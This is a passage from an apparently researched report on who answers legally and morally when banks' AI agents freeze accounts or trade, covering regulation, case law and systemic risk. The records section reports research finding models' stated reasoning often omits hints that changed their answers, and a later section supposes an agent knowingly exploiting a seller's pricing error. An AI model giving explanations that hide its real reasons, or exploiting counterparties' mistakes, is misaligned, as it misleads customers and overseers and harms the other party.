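Philosophers may also disagree because they mean different things by responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it in two. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Question in the payday case |
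|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Whose fault was it? |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | Why did you freeze my account? |
| Public accountability | A public official or body that explains its actions to a forum able to judge them | Who has to explain this in public? |
| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Who will stop it from happening again? |

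The £40,000 payment settles none of these questions. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, deciding who pays doesn't determine who is responsible or how to prevent the harm. And the money went to the company, not to the employees who missed their rent.

The owner may still not know why the bank froze the account. The reviewer can repeat the agent's explanation, but that may not be the real reason for the freeze. The executive can say why she approved the agent, but not why it froze this account. The bank could rerun the case with the employees marked as known payees and see whether the agent still froze the account. If it didn't, the owner would have a real explanation. But the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model, or may treat how it works as a trade secret.

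Public accountability applies mainly to governments and others with a public function, so a private bank may not owe it to the removals company. It matters more when a bank does a government's work. California's employment department, for example, couldn't have explained Bank of America's freezes to claimants or to the public, because the bank had not told it about the filter. Compensating the cardholders later doesn't make up for the department's inability to explain the freezes.

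Once a payout has been made, active responsibility is the most important of the four, because it concerns preventing the same harm on the next payday. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways it can fail. People may not realise that preventing the harm is their job, as when the data team thinks its only job is to label payees correctly. Or they may realise it but lack the training, means or motivation to act, like a reviewer who can see that a freeze will delay wages but has no way to reach the company.

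Paying compensation can weaken the incentive to fix the problem. Five frozen payrolls a year, at £40,000 in compensation each, cost the bank £200,000. If an early-morning team to phone these companies would cost £300,000 a year, a bank that considers only its own costs will keep paying compensation. This might be fair if the payments covered all the harm, but the bank pays the employees nothing.

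### When the nearest person takes the blame

People who have been harmed usually want someone to be angry at. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think much of the dispute about AI comes down to an old question about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Matthias worried that nobody would be a fair target for these reactions, but in practice people may direct them at someone who doesn't deserve them.

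In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system and, usually, of the people who designed and ran it.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators had to infer it from misleading readings. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that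 set off the accident, but chose to keep the reactor running.

Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At one point the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the extreme readings as invalid, and it started again whenever a pilot made the right correction. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

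Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can have failed. Banks can easily write the same rule into their procedures. If the payday agent's specification requires it to refer every freeze to a reviewer, it did its job when the case appeared on his screen at 2:52. The bank could truthfully report that the agent had worked as designed and that the reviewer had left the freeze in place.

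The bank's records would make the reviewer look worse, because his name and the time appear next to his decision, while the supplier's release notes, the data team's definition and the executive's approval are in other files written weeks or months earlier. An investigator who started with the log would find the reviewer first, and a manager under pressure might stop there. Yet the reviewer had one phone number, an explanation from the agent that sounded right and a procedure to follow.

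Being the nearest person doesn't clear the reviewer of blame. If he had confirmed the freeze without phoning anyone, he would deserve some of it. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that blame only them.

Her evidence also doesn't show how often moral crumple zones occur. She chose a few famous accidents and studied mainly how Americans perceived them. In one case she gives, the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, months of inquiries had placed the fault with the manufacturer. A bank that wants to treat its reviewer fairly should therefore finish investigating before it says anyone made a mistake.

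Banking has a counterexample too. The Citigroup trader who mistyped his order was the obvious person to blame, but regulators fined the business.

### Whether committees were any clearer

Banks have seldom left important decisions to one person, so the payday case may not compare as badly with human decision-making as it seems to. Before the bank had an agent, an analyst might have flagged the removals company and a team leader might have approved the freeze, under a policy that the compliance department wrote and a committee passed. If the freeze was a mistake, the analyst could say the team leader had approved it, and the team leader could say it followed the policy. The minutes might record only that "the committee" had approved the policy.

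Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that bureaucracies and companies already produced gaps in blame before machine learning, and that AI adds new versions. It would be unfair to compare an AI agent with an ideal banker who makes every decision alone and takes responsibility for it.

Agents do make it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible for a decision. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this difficulty grows with the complexity of the system. When only people are involved, the bank can question each of them. The team leader can admit to not having read the file, and an analyst with doubts can refuse to sign. The bank can also ask an agent for its reasons, but it may get a plausible story instead of the truth.

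The problem also grows with the number of decisions. A committee that can't say who owned a decision may meet twice a month, while an agent that freezes ten accounts a night makes 3,650 decisions a year with no clear owner.

Delegation can make responsibility clearer in one respect. The old committee may never have decided how many wrongful freezes were acceptable, but the executive had to review and accept a 4% error rate to approve the agent. If the bank records who accepted that rate and why, it may know more about who is responsible for its freezes than it did when people made those decisions.

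### What would narrow the gaps

One of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's two conditions for "meaningful human control" is "tracking", which requires the people and machines together to respond to the reasons that matter. The bank had good reason not to delay wages, but nothing in the agent's instructions, the data or the reviewer's procedure took account of it. When wages are due from an account, a rule that sends any freeze to someone who can deal with it before the payroll run would be enough, even if the model doesn't understand what wages mean to a family.

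Under "tracing", at least one person in the chain must know what the system can and can't do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it, and be able to fulfil that role. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that both conditions are outlines that still need work. A bank can still use tracing before launch to ask which named person will know enough to answer for the agent.

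Naming an owner would mainly narrow the gap in active responsibility. In the payday case, the owner could be the executive, if she saw the release notes and the data team's definitions and could delay an update. Otherwise, naming her would only shift the blame to a more senior person who had no control over the error. She would also need to hear about every wrongful freeze, because she can't prevent the next one if complaints never get past the call centre.

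The reviewer needs the authority and time to change the outcome. He looked at the case at 2:52, about six hours before the wages were due. The agent had to act at once if the bookkeeper was a thief, but nobody had to make the final decision about the payroll before dawn. The bank could have given him a second contact at the company, or had a colleague phone again at seven and release the wages once someone confirmed them. Blaming him would be fairer if he had these options and didn't use them, but if he had neither, the bank shouldn't count his review as a safeguard or blame him for the result.

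When nobody can fully explain an AI agent's decision, the bank should still have a duty to explain what it can and repair the harm. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, writing about similarly opaque medical AI, suggest that the people involved voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. In the payday case, the executive would phone the owner herself, say what the agent had reacted to and admit what the bank couldn't explain. The bank would cover the employees' late fees as well as the company's losses, and tell the owner what it had changed.

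If taking responsibility is voluntary, a bank may do so only when it has little to lose. It should therefore commit before launch to what it will explain and repair, in addition to whatever the law requires. This commitment would also help with public accountability if the bank does a government's work and has to explain to the public body how its system decides.

If the executive set sensible limits, the reviewer did all he could and the agent still froze a company's payroll, there may be nobody to blame. Disciplining the reviewer anyway would give the company's owner someone to be angry at, but it wouldn't stop the agent from freezing another company's payroll.

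## What the law asks of the bank and its managers

Even if nobody deserves moral blame for freezing the removals company's payroll, the bank may have to compensate the company and a manager may have to answer for the decision. The four legal questions are who pays the person harmed, whom a regulator can discipline, who must explain the decision, and what a supervisor may demand to see. These questions are separate, so the bank might owe the company money even if every manager behaved well, and a regulator might fine a manager for poor controls that caused customers no loss. As of December 2026, courts and regulators mostly answer these questions with rules written before banks had AI agents.

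### Who pays the person harmed

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and a bank can't avoid paying by blaming it. An airline tried this in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the same argument would probably fail for a bank too.

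How easily a customer recovers money depends on the kind of error. If a bank's system releases a payment the customer never authorised, British and EU law generally require the bank to refund it by the end of the next business day, whether a person or a program approved it.

A wrongful freeze is harder to challenge, because a bank's terms usually let it delay payments it reasonably suspects. In Britain the removals company could still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and can award more than £400,000. With 60 employees, the company qualifies if its turnover is below £6.5 million and its balance sheet is below £5 million. The employees who missed their rent aren't the bank's customers in this dispute, so they generally can't complain.

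The refund rule depends on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is harder to decide when the customer's own AI agent made it. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay her electricity bill, and it sends £4,000 to a thief because of a forged invoice. She authorised a payment to her electricity supplier, but not the payment the agent made. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they take on if they do.

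If the fault lies in a supplier's model, the bank still has to compensate its own customer, and can then try to recover the money from the supplier. How much it recovers depends mainly on the contract, and suppliers often cap their liability at the fees the bank has paid. If those fees total £200,000, an error that costs the bank £5 million would leave it £4.8 million out of pocket.

Customers will usually struggle to claim from the supplier directly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so it won't help a customer whose bank wrongly froze their account.

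American courts may be more open to claims against suppliers. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court allowed a claim that a hiring-software supplier had acted as the employer's agent. Blycha and colleagues also report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. That case concerns the supplier's own conduct and would not establish who pays when a bank's AI agent makes a bad decision.

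Insurance may not fully cover lawsuits over AI. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a report from Gallagher Re and MIT, which says that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps in cover. There were probably very few such lawsuits in 2021, which would inflate the growth rate.

### Which managers a regulator can discipline

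Britain has had a senior manager regime for banks since 2016. It makes named executives personally answerable to the regulators for particular areas of the business. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator that wants to discipline the executive who approved the payday agent would have to show that:

1. she was a senior manager at the time;
2. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
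3. she was responsible for the activity in which it did so;
4. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach.

A wrongful freeze is therefore not enough by itself to make the executive liable, because the bank may not have broken any rule by making it. Even if the bank did break a rule, the executive is not strictly liable, and the regulator must prove that the steps she took were inadequate.

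A separate conduct rule requires a senior manager who delegates responsibilities to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee them effectively. Because an AI agent isn't a person, the safest reading is that the manager can assign it work but keeps full responsibility for that work.

A manager has to take her reasonable steps before or after the agent decides to freeze an account, because she can't do anything useful in the seconds the decision takes. Before launch, she can find out everything the agent can do, have her staff test it on unusual days such as paydays, and cap the number of accounts it can freeze. While it runs, someone must have the authority and the means to stop it at any hour. Afterwards, she can require a count of wrongful freezes and a new test whenever the supplier changes the model.

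The payday executive had the agent tested and every freeze reviewed, but her reviewer couldn't get the wages paid on time. Whether her steps were reasonable would probably depend on what she knew. The FCA says in its enforcement guidance that it won't judge managers with hindsight, so a payroll problem that nobody had noticed would count against her less than one that appeared in a complaints report she hadn't read.

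The closest precedent is the British bank TSB's move to a new computer platform in 2018, which didn't involve AI. Many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had accepted the supplier's assurance that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed the supplier properly. The case matters for AI because 81% of the British firms surveyed in 2026 relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for their most material supplied systems. They may well have checked those assurances, but a manager who didn't would be in much the same position as Abarca.

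Ignorance may not protect managers either. Blycha and colleagues point out that employees in many organisations use agents without approval. They argue that company directors have to inform themselves about such use, so they ought to have known about the resulting harm. A bank that doesn't know which agents it has would find it hard to show that anybody took reasonable steps to control them.

### Whether British guidance now says enough

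Many executives want the FCA to tell them which steps are enough. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Committee concluded that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority were not doing enough. The Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need to have done their job.

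The FCA has since published two documents on these subjects. The first, on 19 October, gave examples of good practice and areas for improvement. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI before deciding how to govern it. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them, and adding controls later left gaps in accountability. Good practice included senior managers seeking expert help when they needed it, and human oversight that was more than a formality.

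This advice is useful but leaves a lot unclear. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the October document creates no new regulatory expectations. A month later, Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

Six days after Rundle's article, the FCA published its second document, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA expects firms to show that they understand their systems, how autonomous those systems are, and the controls they need "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their own areas. The FCA says its sanctions include fines, bans on individuals, public censure and prosecution. O'Hanlon (2026) reports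 in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that agents also need clear limits to protect consumers.

The FCA has published material on both of the Committee's subjects before the deadline, but it is debatable whether this is the guidance the Committee wanted. Executives now know that they must understand what their AI agents can do in a crisis, but they still have to decide for themselves whether a 4% rate of wrongful freezes is acceptable and how much testing is enough.

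The FCA has good reason not to set a single acceptable error rate, since 4% might be fine for holds that last an hour and terrible for frozen payrolls. But the FCA could publish worked examples, including a payday case, and state which steps would have been sufficient in each. Executives could learn more from one such example than from another page of principles.

The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA isn't asking for new legal powers. According to Legal 500, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to use its existing powers fully.

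### Personal liability in other countries

Other countries set different tests for disciplining individuals, and some make it much harder.

| | Who may answer personally | What the regulator must show | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Senior managers | The bank broke a requirement in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to avoid it | Fines, bans, public censure |
| Australia | "Accountable persons", including directors and senior executives | They did not take reasonable steps to prevent serious damage to the bank's standing or a material breach of certain laws | Disqualification, loss of bonuses |
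| United States | Directors, officers, employees and some others | For a ban: misconduct, a harmful result or personal gain, and dishonesty or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety | Fines, removal, bans |
| European Union | Board members and senior managers, mostly under national law | Varies by country | Vary by country |
| Switzerland | People responsible for serious breaches | They were responsible for a serious breach of supervisory law | Bans of up to five years |

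Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024, is the most explicit about delegation. The statute lists "safeguards against inappropriate delegations of responsibility" among the reasonable steps. This wording fits a bank that gives an AI agent too much authority, though the drafters were presumably thinking of delegation to people.

American regulators must prove much more than British ones to ban an executive. An executive who carelessly approved a badly tested agent could escape a ban if she hadn't acted dishonestly or shown wilful or continuing disregard. The penalties for individuals can still be very large. In 2020, John Stumpf, former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine over the bank's sales practices.

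The EU has no single equivalent of the British regime, but its revised banking directive, applicable from January 2026, requires banks to keep written statements of their senior managers' duties. A supervisor can use these to find out who was in charge of an agent, though what happens to that person depends largely on national law.

### Who must explain the decision

EU data-protection law gives people the clearest right to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A bank can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must let the person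 ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

A bank can plausibly argue that it can't offer card payments without automated decisions, because no employee could check a payment in 200 milliseconds. The argument is weaker for a mortgage, where an underwriter has days. The effect on the customer also matters. A ten-minute hold on a £30 payment probably isn't significant, but a hold that makes someone lose a flat probably is. The removals company has no rights under Article 22 because the GDPR protects only people.

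The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2023 what counts as an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

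The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, the lender could say it didn't know how the agency had reached the score, and the applicant would get no explanation from either.

The ruling concerned an outside agency, but its reasoning could also apply to a bank that adds a human reviewer merely to avoid Article 22. If a fraud reviewer approves almost every freeze in six seconds, the machine has in practice made the decision. This is not true when the reviewer investigates cases and often disagrees with the machine.

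In 2025 the Court ruled on how much an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. The Court said she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

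The bank might tell the customer with the £4,800 payment that it would have released the money if he had added the payee a week earlier. He could understand that without knowing anything about the model. But a thief could learn from the same explanation to wait a week, so the bank might want to keep it secret. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Anti-money-laundering law can restrict explanations further. In Britain it can be a crime to tell a customer that the bank has reported a suspicion about them, so someone with a frozen account may get no explanation.

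Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026. A bank can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The FCA accepts that firms may not be able to explain a complex system in technical detail, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Consumers should at least know that a firm is using AI, what part it plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong.

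In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Customers generally have no equally broad right to know why a bank has frozen their account. Swiss data-protection law requires companies to tell people about significant automated decisions and, with some exceptions, to let them state their views and ask for a person to review the decision.

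### Why the EU treats credit and fraud differently

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness but not AI used to detect financial fraud. The duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them until 2 December 2027.

From then on, a bank that uses AI to score applicants will have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority. It will also have to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Someone harmed by a decision based on the system will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role. A bank that built the system itself will also have the provider's duties, such as managing risks and designing the system so that people can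 oversee it.

The exemption makes sense if the aim is to let banks stop thieves quickly, but a fraud system can do at least as much harm as a credit score. Someone refused a loan is often no worse off than before, while someone with a frozen account can't buy food with their own money. An agent that manages the bank's cash or disconnects its servers isn't on the high-risk list, because the list focuses on harm to individuals' rights and safety.

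A system like Bank of America's fraud filter would probably fall outside the AI Act. The Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, and the filter checked claims against three fixed indicators. A European bank that rejected claims this way would still have duties under payments and data-protection law.

### What the supervisor may demand to see

A supervisor can demand far more from a bank than a customer can. British regulators can require a bank to hand over any information they reasonably need and to pay for a report by an independent expert. According to Legal 500, the FCA has confirmed that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under its existing incident rules. If an invoice agent paid 50 forged invoices before a $500,000 cap stopped it, the bank might have to report the incident even if it recovered all the money. Such reports would give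 regulators some of the evidence that banks don't publish.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks' AI along with the rest of their technology and makes the board ultimately responsible for it. A bank must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. When a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the contract must allow the bank and its supervisors to inspect and audit the supplier, so a bank can't lawfully depend on a supplier's AI agent for such a function if the supplier refuses.

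American supervisors have moved in the other direction. Since 2011, they had relied mainly on their model risk guidance to judge whether banks tested and controlled their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says that generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

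The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and it excludes simple fixed rules. It therefore covers a statistical fraud score, but not an agent that freezes accounts, and probably not Bank of America's filter. Yet an agent has more freedom than a fraud score to do something nobody planned, and the filter harmed people even though it was simple.

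Even where it applies, SR 26-2 is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, and that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew earlier texts on credit-scoring models and on models used to detect money laundering.

American banks still face legal and supervisory limits on how they use agents. KPMG explains that supervisors can criticise a bank when poor risk management contributes to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law. According to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post from a company that sells AI products, a footnote to SR 26-2 says a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The laws on unfair practices and disputed transfers under which the CFPB acted against Bank of America apply whatever technology a bank uses. Brokers remain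 subject to the market access rule. Examiners can ask for an agent's records, though they have no agreed list of what those records should contain.

In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request only collects comments and wouldn't tell banks what to do. In September, Hsu and colleagues wrote that leaving agents out of SR 26-2 had made it harder for regulators to compare banks' agents and spot the unusual ones. They fear that regulators will write poorly targeted rules in a hurry if a serious accident comes first. American bank regulation has often changed after a crisis, so the fear is reasonable.

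Switzerland avoids this gap by applying the same rules to AI as to other technology, so a bank can't claim that its agent is too new to be covered. In December 2024 its regulator, FINMA, told financial firms to keep an inventory of their AI applications, classify them by risk, test and document them, and be able to explain their results. But these principles are general, and give banks little guidance on how to test an agent or when to let it act alone. The Financial Stability Board's guidance is more detailed on oversight, but it isn't binding on banks in any country.

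### When a program makes a bad bargain

A bank's systems also make contracts with other firms, and a court may refuse to undo one that turns out to be a mistake. The best-known case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. The programs involved were conventional.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to supply many of the prices there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but didn't update the program with them, so the program stopped placing new orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It then bought ether, a cryptocurrency, for their accounts at whatever price was available.

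The price it found came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's program normally based its prices on other orders. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set it to quote about 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few orders, which was 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. In seven trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed and reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

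Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. A human trader who knowingly accepted such a mistaken price could have lost the case. But both programs had only followed their instructions, and B2C2's staff didn't know about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at Boonen's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found that he had not known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and had not meant to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when it lacked market data. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades.

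Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, believed the test should instead be what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have realised something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent. The judges were discussing deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Boonen had chosen the fallback price himself, so it made sense to ask why he chose it. Suppose a bank tells an agent to buy currency as cheaply as possible. The agent finds a seller who has misplaced a decimal point and buys everything on offer. The employee who wrote the instruction never thought about misplaced decimal points, and the developer of the model has never heard of the seller. A court that looked only at what these people knew would let the bank keep the profit.

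That seems wrong, especially if the agent logged that the seller had probably made a mistake. The same note from a human trader would give the seller a strong case. If the bank were protected because an agent wrote the note, banks could gain a legal advantage by replacing traders with agents.

A court could keep the test but ask more about what the bank knew. If testing had shown that the agent looked for other people's errors and exploited them, the managers who approved it could hardly claim innocence. But this would reward a bank that didn't test its agent. Mance's question avoids that problem and is probably better suited to agents, because it depends on how the bargain would look to an honest trader rather than on what anyone thought months earlier. Its main disadvantage is uncertainty, since firms that trade at very high speed want to know that a completed trade will stand.

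Courts outside Singapore don't have to follow either approach. Banks can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that either side may cancel a trade priced far from the market, as many exchanges' rules allow. Under Quoine's terms, completed orders were irreversible.

### What records a bank needs

A senior manager who took reasonable steps still has to prove it, perhaps years later. A customer can usually take a complaint to the British ombudsman up to six years after the event, and sometimes longer, so the six months for which the AI Act will require a bank to keep logs is far too short. To reconstruct the payday freeze, the bank would need:

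- the payment details, account history and documents the agent saw, as they were at 2:40 a.m.;
- the versions of the model and its instructions, and the tools and permissions it had that night;
- each request the agent made to another system, and the reply;
- the checks on the freeze, and what the reviewer saw and did;
- who approved the agent's authority, on what test results and for how long.

Hsu and colleagues would add the software around the model, the platform that hosts it and when the configuration was in force. If several agents work together, the bank also needs to know which tasks each could pass to the others. If the platform assigns an agent's tools separately for each session, a general description of the agent won't show what it could do that night. The bank has to record the permissions for every session in a form nobody can alter.

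Blycha and colleagues point out that current standards for connecting agents can establish that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether someone had validly granted that authority. For example, the payday agent's credentials might show that it could freeze accounts, while the committee's minutes show that the bank had approved it only to hold single payments. The bank should keep both records together.

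An agent can often explain its own decision, but a language model generates that explanation as more text, which need not match whatever led to the decision. A bank that keeps only the explanation may therefore have no record of the actual reason. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions that included hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models may do better, and answering test questions is different from freezing accounts. But the payday agent could similarly have reacted to the bookkeeper's new laptop and written only about the 60 new payees.

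An explanation like that could mislead the customer, the executive and the regulator. In response, the bank might fix its definition of a new payee, and then freeze another payroll because someone had bought a laptop.

The bank would learn more from rerunning the case with one fact changed at a time. It has to run each version many times because an agent may not do the same thing twice. Suppose the agent freezes the account in 96 of 100 runs on the original facts. When the bank marks the employees as known payees, the agent freezes it in 94. When the bank instead replaces the new laptop with a familiar one, the agent freezes it in only seven. The laptop therefore mattered much more. The result also gives the owner the kind of explanation the Court of Justice accepted in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

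If the bank rents the model, its contract should therefore require the supplier to keep each old version available for as long as customers can complain about decisions made with it.

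## What changes when many banks delegate at once

Courts and supervisors mostly judge one bank's delegation at a time, but a delegation that is sound for one bank may not be if every bank makes it. A single bank can usually assume that the rest of the financial system keeps working, so a customer whose card fails can use another, and a bank short of cash can borrow from a rival. That assumption fails if many banks' systems do the same thing in the same minute. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* therefore separates the weaknesses of individual firms from system-wide weaknesses, which arise because firms depend on each other and on common technologies.

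### When banks share a model or a supplier

Suppose each of ten banks has a fraud system that wrongly refuses every card payment on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, at least one system fails on nearly 10% of days, but five or more fail on the same day only about once in 40 million days. If all ten banks rent the same model and bad updates cause the failures, all ten systems fail together on three or four days a year. Each bank's own failure rate is 1% in both cases, so no bank could tell from its own records whether its failures were independent or shared.

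Shared suppliers have already caused failures like this. The Financial Stability Board speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes how a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted services across countries in July 2024. A later Google Cloud failure in London hit Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, along with services at several other financial institutions. Neither outage involved a bad decision by an AI, but banks also get many of their most important AI systems from suppliers, so a fault in a popular model could spread in the same way.

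An outage is obvious, but banks may take longer to notice that their models are all making the same wrong judgement. Suppose 100 trading agents each misjudge a price by about $1. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will be off by about 10 cents. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.3, the average will be off by about 55 cents, and adding a million more agents would barely reduce that error.

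In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) call this remaining error a risk floor and test the idea in a simulated market. More capable language models behaved more alike. Adding agents made the market less risky when their shared reasoning was accurate, but their similarity became a liability when they all received the same misinformation. If this holds outside the simulation, banks that each sensibly choose the best available model could make the system more fragile.

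### The flash crash and what trading halts changed

Automated systems can also make a problem worse by reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces their summary.

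An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010), the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is a reasonable way for one seller to avoid swamping a market, but it works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

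There were few buyers that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them to each other. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly 49% of the volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Every resale counted as volume. If traders resold the same 10,000 contracts three times, volume rose by 30,000, and the selling program, which based its sales on volume, could sell another 2,700. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

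The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders and led to the rally. CME has an interest in crediting its own software, but the timing supports its account. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes afterwards because the pause covered only the futures.

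People still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to it, and he later pleaded guilty. The programs made the fall worse, however much of it was his doing.

Regulators responded by requiring every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains. They later replaced that rule with price bands and tightened the halts that cover the whole market.

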